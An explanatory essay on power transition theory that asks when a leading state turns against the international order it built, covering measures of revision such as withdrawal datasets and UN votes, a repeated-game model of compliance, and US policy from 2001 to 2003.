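# When the leading state turns against the international order it built

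## Why the leading state was assumed to be satisfied

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds that a major war between great powers is most likely when a rising state draws level with the most powerful one and dislikes the international rules it has to live under. Organski and his followers wrote a great deal about the rising state but relatively little about the most powerful one, which they assumed was content with the rules because it had made them. Their theory therefore does not account for a leading state that leaves, blocks or rewrites the order it built.

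The leading state is the most powerful state in the international system. Scholars call it the dominant power, the hegemon or, when it has no peer, the unipole. Britain held the position for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States has held it since 1945. The international order is the settled rules, institutions and practices by which states deal with one another. It includes the United Nations Charter's ban on conquest and the International Monetary Fund's voting formula, which gives the largest contributors the most votes.

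### The pyramid and the challenger

Organski described international politics as a pyramid, whereas most theories of international relations start from anarchy, in which no government stands above the states and each has to look after itself. According to Carsten Rauch's summary in *Beyond Peace and War* (2015), the leading state designed the order to suit its own wishes and interests, and has guaranteed and defended it ever since, partly by force and partly through international organisations in which it and its allies hold an outsized share of the votes. The other great powers are below it, and the lesser states are below them. Some of these states benefit from the order, while others get little from it, or believe they do, and come to regard it as rigged. The leading state can ignore such complaints from weak states, but not from a great power.

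States change position in the pyramid because they grow at different speeds, and *Power Transition Theory*, by Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, traces the danger of war to these differences. Growth depends mostly on conditions inside a country, such as the size of its population and its government's ability to draw on its resources, so a leading state can do little to hold a rival back. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that even after a disastrous defeat, a country returns to its earlier growth path in only about two decades.

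A challenger is a rising state whose power approaches that of the leading state. By convention, the two count as equals once the challenger has 80 percent of the leader's resources, often measured by gross domestic product. *Realism and Power Transition Theory* (Rauch 2018) describes a corridor from 80 to 120 percent of the leading state's power, within which any other state is its equal. Organski disagreed with the older balance-of-power doctrine, which holds that peace is likely when rival alliances are evenly matched. He thought equality between the top two states made war more likely because each could hope to win, while a much weaker state would be foolish to attack and a much stronger one would have no need to.

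Equality supplies only the opportunity, while the motive comes from dissatisfaction. A state is satisfied to the extent that it prefers the existing order to the changes it could realistically obtain. The standard example of a satisfied rising state is the United States, whose economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880 without a war. The political scientist Jack Levy defends the usual reading of this case in an *H-Diplo* roundtable on the work of Steve Chan, a leading critic of the theory (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). Levy argues that the Americans plausibly accepted the liberal order of the day and wanted a bigger share of its benefits. Rauch is less sure that the case shows satisfaction. The United States kept out of European politics long after it had become the strongest power, and on his account it delayed the transition for decades.

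Dissatisfaction is an attitude, whereas revision is an attempt to change or end rules of the order, by force or by peaceful means. By this definition, both Germany and Turkey pursued revision in 1936. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in breach of its treaties, while Turkey asked the other powers for new rules on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean and got them at a conference. Some scholars use the word more narrowly; Zhang quotes a definition that reserves it for changes that involve conflict or are prone to cause it. Levy separates dissatisfaction from revision because many dissatisfied states never act. Small ones lack the means, and some great powers choose a course with less risk of war.

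According to the theory, a dissatisfied challenger that has become as powerful as the leader will probably fight, since those who profit from an order rarely agree to rebuild it at their own expense. Organski's followers have never agreed on when the challenger attacks. In 1958 he thought it would attack before overtaking the leader. After a fuller study of the cases, he and Kugler concluded in *The War Ledger* (1980) that it attacks afterwards. Later work in the same school moved back towards his original view.

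This account does not explain why the two sides would go to war if both can see the shift in power coming and could adjust the rules as it happens. Kim and Morrow argued in 1992 that rational states press for changes whenever they expect to gain by it and win concessions as they rise, so grievances should not pile up. One reason bargaining can still break down is the commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain after power has shifted. German leaders in 1914 feared that a growing Russia, allied with France, would soon wreck their plans for a war on two fronts. No promise Russia might have made that summer could have bound it once it was stronger a few years later. A state in relative decline may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

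### Satisfied by definition

A leading state in decline might start the war itself, which is a problem for Organski's school. The school has generally been able to blame the challenger because it held that the leading state was, by definition, satisfied with the international order. Rauch finds this claim in two of the school's main texts, from 1996 and 2000.

There were sensible reasons to assume that the leading state was satisfied. It wrote the rules, so they reflect its convictions as well as its interests, and states do not ordinarily rebel against an order they designed. It also benefits most from that order, through votes, favorable trade terms, and norms of conduct that resemble its own habits. Because its share of the benefits is the largest, almost any renegotiation would reduce it, which gives the state a strong motive to protect the order. But critics of the theory noticed early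 that its proponents seldom specified these benefits, so nobody could check whether the leading state was still receiving them.

The school's account of preventive war depends on the assumption that the leading state is satisfied. In the 2000 book *Power Transitions*, Ronald Tammen and several co-authors argued that a declining leader would not attack its challenger first, because an attack would break the leader's own rules and unsettle, perhaps destroy, its alliance of satisfied states. This argument works only if the leader values its rules above its position, and Levy finds it unpersuasive. Declining states have many reasons to avoid a preventive war, and he doubts that respect for norms ranks high among them. He also sees no reason why allies who like the existing order should mind a broken norm more than the arrival of a new power with an order of its own.

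Researchers also built the assumption into their measurements. Organski had suggested two signs that a state is dissatisfied: it has no alliance with the leading state, and it had no hand in creating the order. Later scholars compared each country's alliances with the leader's and treated similarity as satisfaction. *Is Hegemonic Satisfaction Innate?*, a 2017 essay in E-IR, an online publication on international relations, points out that such a measure can only find the leading state satisfied, because it compares that state with itself. The measures are weak for other states too. In *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, Greve and Levy (2017) judge that scholars have not adequately measured satisfaction, though it is the theory's key variable.

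The assumption also has a logical problem. Rauch insists that satisfaction must be independent of a state's power and rank, because otherwise the theory is circular and its second variable, satisfaction, merely repeats the first, power. Organski's followers meet this requirement for rising states, describing some as satisfied and others as dissatisfied at the same level of power, but they infer the leading state's satisfaction from its rank. They could reply that the leading state is satisfied because it wrote the rules, which is a historical fact independent of rank. That reply is fair for the first years of an order, but fifty years later it depends on whether the rules or the state have changed.

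### Objections to the assumption

Chan's *China, the U.S., and the Power-Transition Theory* (2008) uses power-transition theorists' own premises to challenge the assumption that the leading state is satisfied. These theorists must distinguish power from satisfaction, because a rising state that grew more satisfied with every gain in power would never become a dangerous challenger. A state that does become one must therefore want something that more power does not bring. Chan asks why the same would not be true of the leading state, and why a government that sought more power throughout its rise would stop wanting it once it led.

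Offensive realists hold that states always try to gain power over their rivals. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, wrote in 2001 that states defend the status quo only when they completely dominate the system. Few leading states have come close to such dominance.

Chan sometimes draws more from this argument than it supports. A state can want more power and still prefer to pursue it under the existing rules, and a leading state with most of the votes and most of the allies has good reason to. So wanting more power does not by itself make a leader dissatisfied with its order, but it does mean that the leader cannot be assumed to be satisfied. Levy agrees with Chan that the question must be settled by observation and measurement rather than by definition. Chan reads the record as showing that the United States has been a revisionist power while at the top and that China for the most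 part has not. Tadeusz Kugler, another contributor to the roundtable, disputes the claim about China, citing its navy, its seizures in the South China Sea and its border clashes with India.

Rauch's objection is more useful for explaining particular cases, because it explains how a satisfied leader might become dissatisfied. He grants that a state which has just won its position and arranged the rules to its liking will be content with them, but he objects that theorists treated this early contentment as permanent. Over a long period of dominance, the order can drift from its original design. Institutions acquire members, staff and precedents, and their decisions may come to bind the founder in ways it never planned. The *E-IR* essay sketches how this could happen in trade. If the open trade system can now run without American leadership, as the political scientist John Ikenberry has argued,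 it may also have stopped delivering the special advantages that the United States expected from building it.

A leading state can also become dissatisfied because it has changed while the order has not. Its interests may shift, or a new elite may come to power with different ideas of what the country needs, and rules that suited the old governing class no longer suit the new one. The essay treats the election of Donald Trump in 2016 as such a change, and as more a consequence of American discontent than a cause of it. Rauch adds in a note that a leading state may be dissatisfied even if it accepts the present order, because it objects to the one it expects its challenger to build.

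Satisfaction is also distinct from what Rauch calls will to power, a state's readiness to use its resources to shape the world. A leading state may still approve of the rules but be tired of upholding them, and so let the order lapse without trying to replace it. A dissatisfied state with a strong will to power may try to remake the rules. Rauch derives a table of peaceful and violent transitions from such combinations. A leader's retreat from its commitments is therefore not sufficient evidence that it has come to dislike the order.

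Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, go further than either critic and deny that the order ever belonged to the leading state. They find that no state has been able, for any extended period, to order the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. If that is right, the phrase "its own order" is always partly a simplification, because the rules contain concessions to other states from the beginning and the leading state has always had something to complain about. The finding still leaves room for a state that shaped the rules more than any other but compromised on some of them to win consent. That state would be satisfied with parts of the order and unhappy with others, which the usual division of states into satisfied and dissatisfied cannot express. Rauch (2016), in *Adjusting Power Transition Theory*, wants to abandon that division altogether.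 His example is Germany in the 1920s, which the standard account classifies as satisfied but which he finds was dissatisfied to a degree that rose and fell over the decade.

Lebow and Valentino also reject most of the rest of the theory. They count few power transitions, most of them peaceful, and think wars have more often caused transitions than resulted from them. The theory's defenders disagree. J. Patrick Rhamey, in the same roundtable as Levy, argues that its core claim is that equality of power makes war more probable, and that research has consistently confirmed this. He considers who attacks, when, and how to measure satisfaction to be open empirical questions that leave the core intact. Chan answers that many of those tests examined only shifts in power and left out dissatisfaction, so they cannot vindicate a theory that requires both. Neither view requires the leading state to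 be satisfied. A scholar can keep the link between equality and war and let the leading state's satisfaction vary like any other state's.

A state's satisfaction depends on how the existing order compares with the changes it could get, so satisfaction can fall for more than one reason. The order may burden the leading state more or benefit it less. It may also serve the state as well as before, while the state's prospects without it have improved. Which of these changes turns a leading state against its own rules, and under what conditions?

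## How to tell whether a leading state is revising its order

Researchers can't observe whether a government is satisfied with the international order, so they have to infer it from what the government does and says. They need a way to recognise that a leading state has turned against its own rules before they can explain why. The United States under George W. Bush was hard to classify. It invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval and claimed a right to strike first against possible threats, and some observers began to call it a revisionist state. But in Organski's theory a revisionist state wants to displace the leader, and the United States was the leader and plainly wanted to remain so.

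### Rules and military power

Scholars usually place states on a single scale, from those that would sacrifice anything to change the status quo to those that would sacrifice anything to keep it. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, object that this scale leaves out what the state is unhappy about. They use two scales instead, one for discontent with the distribution of military power and one for discontent with the rest of the international order, including its rules, its institutions, and how it distributes trade and status.

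A leading state will usually be content with the military balance, since it has the most power, but it may still dislike the order's rules. Cooley and colleagues call a state reformist if it accepts the military balance but wants a different order. The term doesn't imply approval, and a reformist state may want very deep changes.

A leading state may attack the rules of its own order for domestic reasons, as when a new elite takes office, but it may also do so to protect its lead. It might conclude, for instance, that open markets are helping a challenger grow, and try to close them before the challenger catches up. The more such a government cares about its primacy, the more of the order it may be willing to give up. If a single scale combined its commitment to keeping its lead with its commitment to changing the rules, the two would cancel out and the state would land somewhere in the middle,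 as if it cared little about either.

This is roughly where Cooley and colleagues place the Bush administration and, for different reasons, the first Trump administration. They think it probably explains why America's allies did not arm against it over Iraq. The allies opposed the war in the United Nations, largely in the name of existing norms, but American actions did not threaten the allies' military standing. Their restraint is weak evidence by itself, though. The political scientist Robert Pape thought that directly confronting so strong a state would do too much harm to any one country that tried it. If so, the allies would have acted the same way whatever they believed about American aims.

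The second scale also helps analysts avoid misreading an arms build-up. A declining leader may rearm to defend its position against states that want different rules, and such rearmament does not change the order. Conquest is harder to classify because the rules about it have changed. Sixteenth-century princes regarded war for territory as normal, so seizing a province did not challenge the existing order, whereas a state that annexes territory today breaks one of the central rules of the current order. Whether an act counts as revision depends on the rules in force at the time. Chan, in a seminar abstract for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, complains that analysts rarely make clear which order they mean.

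### From unpaid dues to rival bodies

The acts that can count as revision run from fairly mild to very strong:

- The state withholds money. Every Republican president from Ronald Reagan to Donald Trump stopped all American payments to the UN Population Fund, according to the political scientist Tim Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*.
- It blocks a body's work from inside, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization (WTO) by refusing to let it appoint new appeal judges.
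- It breaks a rule, for example by charging a tariff above the ceiling it agreed to.
- It leaves, as the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996.
- It writes a rival rule. The Bush administration's doctrine of preemption claimed a right to use force before a threat had become imminent, which the UN Charter, on the usual reading, does not allow.
- It founds a rival body. The standard example comes from a rising state: China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which lends for many of the same purposes as the World Bank.

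This ranking is based on how far each act goes towards replacing a rule, which may not match how much damage the act does. If a state leaves a court, the remaining members can still use it, whereas a state that stays and blocks the appointment of judges can close the court to everyone.

The milder acts are also ambiguous, since a state may just have tired of paying for the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts recent American conduct into four kinds: retreat, rebel, replace and reform. These describe aims as much as acts, and the same act can serve different aims. A government may cut off money to an international body either to retreat from it or to force reforms on it. Even leaving is often a bargaining move. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing in 2026 for the political science site Good Authority, count 387 withdrawals by all countries from international organisations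 between 1914 and 2022. In about two-thirds of them, the departing state wanted to negotiate some change, and half of the states that left came back.

The United States never signed the 1997 treaty banning landmines, but its refusal did not change the existing rules. If a new treaty would itself change the order, a state that refuses to join may even be defending the status quo. Heinkelmann-Wild therefore distinguishes such refusals from withdrawals from existing agreements.

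Withdrawing a signature from a treaty goes further than declining to sign it, but not as far as leaving an institution. Bill Clinton signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, and George W. Bush withdrew the signature. The International Bar Association's *Trump administration withdraws from dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move* cites this as an earlier American exit, although the United States had never joined the court. Bush took back a provisional commitment to a new institution.

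### Breaking a rule and rejecting it

Jones and Hameiri, in *Evidence on Chinese Approaches to Global Governance*, told a British parliamentary committee that Western states, particularly the United States, break the rules of their own order more often than anyone else, and that China is conservative by comparison. But frequent breaches don't by themselves show that the leading state is dissatisfied with the order, because not every breach is a rejection of it. The number of breaches partly reflects opportunity, since a leading state uses force and imposes sanctions in more places than other states do and has less reason to fear punishment.

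Many of these breaches are hypocrisy, in which a state breaks a rule but still professes it and wants other states to obey it. The political scientist Martha Finnemore has argued that a sole superpower can hardly avoid some hypocrisy, because the general principles it preaches will sometimes conflict with one another or with its interests, but that too much hypocrisy undermines its legitimacy. A hypocritical state usually excuses itself in the rule's own terms, by disputing the facts or claiming an exception, whereas a state that rejects a rule argues that the rule is bad or is no longer binding.

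The Bush administration denied that its "enhanced" interrogation methods were torture, and so left the ban on torture in place. But with its preemption doctrine, it openly claimed that the old rule on the use of force no longer suited the world. The denial may have changed the rules as much as the open claim did. If a government narrows the meaning of torture to excuse itself, and other governments borrow the excuse, the ban weakens even though no one has renounced it.

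A researcher therefore needs to look at statements and conduct together. A state that endorses the order's rules while breaking them would seem satisfied with the order if judged only by its statements, and opposed to it if judged only by its conduct.

### Comparing the United States with China

In *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations*, Chan, Hu and He (2019) tried to replace labels such as "revisionist" with evidence. They compared the United States and China over time on three indicators: policy statements, participation in international institutions and agreements, and votes in the United Nations. The results went against the common belief that a rising power tends to be revisionist and that the leading state always defends the order. Chan goes further in the RSIS abstract, saying that the leading state can abandon and even dismantle the pillars of an order it previously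 supported, and can do so before its decline ends.

This comparison usefully holds both states to the same standard, but they started from different places. China took its seat at the United Nations only in 1971 and had yet to join most international organisations, so its participation was almost bound to rise. The United States already belonged to most of the bodies it had helped to found, so it had more room to leave organisations than to join new ones. Measures based on participation and UN votes would also miss the seizures in the South China Sea that Tadeusz Kugler holds against China.

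UN votes are the easiest of the three indicators to misread. When the United States votes almost alone, either it or the other members may have changed position. When the General Assembly first voted on a resolution against the American embargo on Cuba, in 1992, 59 states voted in favour, 3 voted against and 71 abstained. In 2015 the count was 191 to 2. The United States voted no both times, and its isolation grew because states that had abstained began voting in favour. *Canary in the coal mine* (2017) examines a similar shift towards China by four states, whose votes changed substantially on subjects such as national sovereignty and human rights.

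One way to tell whether the leading state or other states have moved is to track each state's votes on resolutions that recur each year in nearly the same words. Eric Voeten, a political scientist who studies UN voting, concluded in Good Authority in February 2026 that the United States was moving away from the rest of the world, rather than the reverse.

Voting with the majority also does not always mean supporting the existing order. In December 1974 the General Assembly adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which gave governments wide freedom to nationalise foreign property. The United States was one of only six states to vote against it, and it was defending older rules on investment. A measure that equates isolation with revision would wrongly count the American vote as an attempt to revise the order.

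The voting record also has a smaller flaw, because since the mid-1950s governments have been able to tell the UN Secretariat after a vote how they had meant to vote. Anyone who uses the record has to choose between the original and amended votes. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, ask why governments amend their votes once the result is known.

### Counting American withdrawals

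Heinkelmann-Wild's ExitUS dataset follows the United States alone, from 1945 to 2024, and records the occasions on which it ended its support for an international institution. He distinguishes "hard" withdrawal, in which the United States gives up its formal membership, from "soft" withdrawal, in which it remains a member or signatory on paper but ends its commitment. Heinkelmann-Wild, in *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen* (2025), records a case when the United States does any of the following:

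- ends its membership in an international organisation;
- ends its participation in an international agreement;
- stops all its contributions to an organisation;
- signs an agreement and fails to ratify it within four years.

He chose four years because by then elections will have changed Congress and perhaps the presidency, so politicians who wanted to ratify will have had a chance to do so. If a funding cut or a missing ratification later leads to a formal exit, he counts the exit as a second case.

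These rules yield 166 cases. More than a third come from three presidential terms: Clinton's second and Bush's first, with 20 each, and Trump's first, with 19. A Republican Congress was largely responsible for Clinton's high figure, and across the whole period withdrawals were more common when Republicans controlled Congress. An earlier version of the data, which ended in 2020, had 115 cases, with 40 from the Cold War (a little under one a year) and 75 from the years after it (more than two a year).

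Heinkelmann-Wild concludes in *ExitUS Dataset* that American withdrawals are not confined to recent years, phases of relative decline or unilateralist presidents. This fits the idea that a leading state likes some parts of its order and dislikes others from the start. It is also evidence against tracing the withdrawals to Trump alone.

The later version has 51 more cases than the earlier one but covers only four more years. Even if Joe Biden's term had 20 cases, as many as Clinton's second, about 30 would be left over. Those must come from wider coverage or different coding, so a trend that mixed the two versions would be meaningless.

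New commitments matter as well as withdrawals. *Maga Carta* (Schütte 2025), a chapter of the Munich Security Report, uses the same author's data to compare American engagement with disengagement. Net of new commitments, Trump's first administration disengaged from more organisations and agreements than any other since the Cold War. The Clinton and Bush terms with 20 withdrawals must therefore have included more new commitments to offset them.

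This difference matters because of the fourth coding rule. A president who signs many treaties gives the Senate many chances not to ratify them, and each failure to ratify counts as a withdrawal. Heinkelmann-Wild finds that the United States withdrew, at least for a time, from 61 of the 112 agreements it had signed but from only 26 of 129 organisations. He attributes the gap to the informal influence that a powerful member can have through an organisation's staff. The coding may also explain part of the gap. An organisation is counted only if the United States leaves or stops paying, but an agreement can be counted because of inaction alone, so some of the 61 are closer to refusals to join than to exits.

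ExitUS also does not record several of the acts listed above, namely partial funding cuts, obstruction, breaches of rules and the founding of rival bodies. It therefore omits the blocking of appointments of WTO appeal judges, which Trump pursued and Biden continued. Heinkelmann-Wild suggests that later research should add public rejection, obstruction and non-compliance.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use a much narrower definition. They count only legal departures from formal organisations, which must have at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. In the Good Authority article, they count 18 American withdrawals, the first in 1919. Of the 66 bodies that Trump said in January 2026 the United States would leave, only six meet their definition.

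### UNESCO as a test case

The United States has repeatedly left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. Reagan took the country out in 1984 and George W. Bush brought it back in 2003. In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine, and two American laws from the early 1990s then required Barack Obama's government to stop all payments. The United States lost its vote in 2013, left under Trump at the end of 2018 and returned under Biden in 2023. In July 2025 Trump announced another departure, which takes effect at the end of December 2026.

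The table applies the coding rules to each of these events. The last column shows what a researcher would find in a simple list of members.

| Event | ExitUS | Formal exits only | List of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984: leaves | One case, hard | One withdrawal | Absent |
| 2003: returns | No new case | No withdrawal | Member |
| 2011: stops all payments | One case, soft | No withdrawal | Member |
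| 2013: loses its vote | No new case | No withdrawal | Member |
| 2018: leaves | One case, hard | One withdrawal | Absent |
| 2023: returns | No new case | No withdrawal | Member |
| 2025–26: announces exit | After the data end | One withdrawal, once in effect | Member until the exit takes effect |

Up to 2024, then, UNESCO accounts for three cases in ExitUS and two in the narrower count. A list of members would miss the years after 2011 when the United States was a member but paid nothing. General Assembly votes would show none of these events directly, because none took place there. Of these measures, only policy statements would show that Obama's government wanted to keep paying and asked Congress for permission. ExitUS correctly records that the United States ended its support in 2011, but the cause was a decision by UNESCO's other members together with laws that Congress had passed two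 decades earlier.

Presidents of both parties took the United States back in, and these returns suggest a recurring quarrel with one organisation more than a settled rejection of the order. ExitUS still counts a withdrawal after the United States returns. The 2021 version recorded how long each absence lasted, but only up to ten years, so the 19-year absence that began in 1984 would look the same as a ten-year one.

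A count also weights every case equally. In ExitUS, a president's decision to stop paying the UN Population Fund and the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 each count as one case. Researchers could weight institutions by budget, membership or legal force, but these would produce different rankings. UNESCO includes nearly every state but has a modest budget, while NATO has 32 members and a promise of mutual defence on which much of Europe's security depends.

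## When a growing advantage makes the rules unnecessary

A leading state can turn against rules that serve it as well as they ever did because it has come to expect more without them. A state accepts international limits on what it may do for the sake of what it gets in return. Ikenberry, in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), describes this as a trade in freedom of action. Every government would like to act freely while all the others follow rules. The others won't agree to that, so each gives up some freedom to make the rest more predictable.

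The leading state gains more from this bargain when it needs other states' bases, markets or soldiers. As its power grows, it may become able to do the same things alone, or to pressure others into helping. It then gets less in return for the limits it accepted, and those limits start to look like only a burden.

Robert Gilpin wrote in 1981 that a leading state will try to change the international system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, point out that scholars never seriously applied this test to the United States for a quarter of a century. In the 1980s they believed the country was in decline and assumed the costs of changing the system would be too high. The Soviet collapse then left it far ahead of every other state. By 2006 it accounted for 46 percent of the world's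 military spending and more than a quarter of world output at market prices. The benefits of changing the system might by then have exceeded the costs, but most researchers still assumed that the leading state was satisfied with it.

### The condition for keeping the rules

A repeated game, in which a player faces the same choice period after period, makes the argument more exact. In each period the leading state either keeps the rules or breaks them, and its decision depends on four quantities:

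- c is its payoff in each period under the rules.
- d is its one-time payoff in the period when it breaks them, while other states are still complying.
- p is the unilateral payoff, which is what it can expect in each later period if it acts without the rules.
- δ is the weight it puts on the next period, between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.9 means that a benefit one period from now is worth 90 percent of the same benefit today.

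If the state keeps the rules indefinitely, it receives c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1−δ). If it breaks them, it receives d at once and p in every period from the next one on, which adds up to d + δp/(1−δ). Compliance therefore pays if

c/(1−δ) ≥ d + δp/(1−δ).

Solving for p gives the highest unilateral payoff at which the state still complies:

p ≤ [c − (1−δ)d]/δ.

Suppose c = 10, d = 14 and δ = 0.9. Keeping the rules is then worth 10/0.1 = 100. At p = 6, breaking them is worth 14 + 54 = 68, so the leading state keeps them. It breaks them once p exceeds 8.6/0.9, or about 9.56.

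| Unilateral payoff p | Value of breaking the rules (keeping them is worth 100) | Smallest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 86 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 95 | 0.80 |
| 9.5 | 99.5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 104 | None below 1 |
| 11 | 113 | None below 1 |

Complying with the rules is worth 10 to the state in every row. A state that was content with them at p = 6 breaks them at p = 10, although its votes, trade terms and treaties have not changed. It starts breaking them when acting alone is still worth slightly less than complying, because the one-time gain makes up the difference.

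The last column concerns patience. In most repeated games, players who care enough about the future will cooperate, so the usual remedy for cheating is to get them to take a longer view. That remedy weakens as p rises and stops working once p reaches c, because a patient state that expects to do better alone has good reason to leave.

The model treats c as fixed, but other states can offer the leading state better terms to keep it in the order. If they raised c to 12, the threshold would rise to about 11.8, and the order would survive on new terms. The value of c can also fall, as it may for a declining state that finds the order too burdensome. The model also treats the order as a single package, but a government can leave an arms treaty and stay in a trade agreement. Finally, the model assumes that a state that leaves cannot return. Other members often readmit such a state, so it loses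 less by leaving than the formula implies.

The hardest quantity to know is p, because it includes everything other states might do in response. Greater power does not guarantee a higher p. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth distinguish a state's resources from its influence, and in the journal issue they introduce, several contributors doubt that American influence grew with American resources after 1991. Stephen Walt argues that the Soviet collapse removed one of the main reasons for middle-ranking powers to defer to Washington. Mastanduno makes a similar point about economic disputes, in which the United States could no longer exploit its partners' need for protection. A government will also act on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong.

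### Jervis's revolutionary hegemon

In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006), a political scientist at Columbia University, found that the United States was behaving more like a revolutionary state. Yet he shared the usual view that a leading state should want to protect its order. He thought this especially true of the United States after the Cold War, when it had a greater share of world power than any other country in history.

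Jervis compared American policy after September 2001 with that of the 1990s. A 1992 draft of the Pentagon's Defense Guidance, which Paul Wolfowitz supervised, called for forces so strong that no country would consider competing with them. It also called for the United States to handle enough of other countries' problems that they would not need powerful forces of their own. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton broadly followed this approach and intervened mainly to prevent or reverse shocks such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. After September 2001, American doctrine held that peace was possible only if all important states were democracies, and that the United States might have to attack some dangerous states before they became more dangerous. Jervis thought this was closer to Napoleon's foreign policy than to that of Metternich, who helped rebuild the European order after Napoleon's defeat.

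Part of Jervis's explanation is opportunity. With no equal to watch, the United States could turn its attention and forces elsewhere. Almost every government at least professed democratic values, so American leaders could easily believe this was the best time to remake the world in their own image. In his 2009 article *Unipolarity*, Jervis adds that standard balance-of-power arguments do not imply that other states will form a coalition against such a strong country. A later version, in a 2011 book edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, concludes that such a state will probably be hard to restrain, no matter how benign its intentions are.

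Power also widens a state's interests, and a state with interests everywhere can find threats everywhere. Rome had no equal but never established stable frontiers. Britain founded trading posts in Africa and Asia and then expanded inland, partly because it couldn't keep order around them. Jervis thinks the American frontier is ideological and that any important undemocratic state can seem to lie beyond it. Small threats also look larger once the big ones are gone. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the 2009 article also gives a psychological reason: people tend to worry more about the future when they like the present.

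This part of the argument is hard to test because almost any event can count as a threat to a state with worldwide interests. It also predicts that the United States would have been more active abroad in the 1990s than it was. The country already had no peer in 1994, but it did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda.

Jervis's remaining argument is that a legal system applies the same rules to every state, whereas the leader in a hegemonic system has duties that no other state has. If it is supposed to stop other countries' problems early, it will use force more often than they do, and its soldiers will face a greater risk of prosecution. Other governments may want to embarrass it, out of jealousy or for domestic advantage. The leader also can't foresee every situation in which it will have to act, so it is unlikely to accept any fixed set of rules.

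This argument is persuasive only if the leading state has such a role. The Bush administration chose the task of transforming the system, and a government that only wanted to deter attacks on its allies would have had less to fear from a court. But if a state does take on the role, its power makes equal rules more burdensome for it. Growing power can therefore weaken compliance both by creating opportunities, which raise p, and by bringing wider fears and an exposed role, which lower the value the state places on c.

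### The power to go it alone

Other states may resist when the leading state acts alone, but they may also follow because being left out would be worse. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber based a theory of institutions on this second possibility in his 2000 book *Ruling the World*. He called the ability to proceed without others "go-it-alone power".

Suppose a smaller state gets a payoff of 5 under existing arrangements. The leading state then founds a new body that gives the smaller state 4 if it joins and 2 if it stays out. The smaller state joins because the arrangement that gave it 5 no longer exists. It is worse off than before, though anyone who sees it join might conclude that the new body benefits all its members.

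In his book, Gruber applies the idea to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once the United States and Canada had their own free trade agreement, Mexico risked losing trade and investment if it stayed out, even if its leaders would have preferred that neither agreement existed. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004), whose main case is the European monetary regime, he argues that states have more influence over the design of institutions if they can remove the status quo in this way, or if they are the least unhappy with having no institution at all.

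Growing power therefore need not lead to withdrawal. A leading state that can do well alone can threaten to leave, then stay in return for better terms, which raises c along with p. This still revises the order, but a list of withdrawals would not include it. Richard Rosecrance, a scholar of trade and power, credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join institutions, but in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* he disputes Gruber's explanation for why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous. Smaller states may join some of them because membership is useful, even when no one has taken away a better alternative.

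### The United States from 2001 to 2003

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 best fits the argument about growing power. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Each side accepted the limit because the other could have responded with its own defences and more missiles. By 2001 Russia was much weaker and could hardly afford such a race. That December, George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave under the treaty's exit clause, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

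Withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did the United States little immediate harm. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he and George W. Bush signed a new agreement to reduce deployed nuclear warheads. Russia did renounce START II, an earlier arms treaty, but it had never come into force. The long-term harm is less clear. When Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to the American withdrawal. If that was his real reason, the Bush administration had mistaken a temporary Russian weakness for a permanent one.

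The International Criminal Court is a weaker case for go-it-alone power. It came into being in July 2002, two months after Bush withdrew the American signature. The states that wanted the court had gone ahead without the United States, leaving it outside. Washington used its strength to obtain exemptions. An American law of August 2002 barred military aid to many members of the court unless they agreed not to hand over Americans. The Security Council also asked the court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers from non-member states for a year. It renewed the request in 2003, but in 2004 the United States could not get enough votes to renew it again.

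Jervis's argument about role explains this behaviour better than a general dislike of international law would. The United States had supported the special tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which the Security Council set up and which posed little danger to American soldiers. But it objected to a permanent court that might try its own citizens on the same terms as everyone else's.

The National Security Strategy of September 2002, which set out the preemption doctrine, shows the same wish for a separate position. Jervis calls the doctrine prevention because the threats were not yet imminent. The strategy also included a warning to other nations not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression. Jervis finds this consistent with hegemony. If the leading state deals with dangers early, other states do not need to, and it will not want them to.

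In Iraq, the administration treated other states' consent as useful but not necessary. In November 2002 it won a unanimous Security Council resolution that gave Iraq a final chance to disarm. It then failed to gather support for a second resolution but invaded anyway in March 2003. The administration would not have spent months seeking consent it thought worthless. It also defended the invasion to the Council under earlier resolutions on Iraq, and so left the Charter's general rule on force formally in place.

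The United States defeated Iraq's army with few allies, but governing the country with so few soon proved harder. It wanted troops and money from other countries and international recognition for a new Iraqi government, and it went back to the Council in May and October 2003. If its estimate of p rested mainly on its military strength, the estimate was too high.

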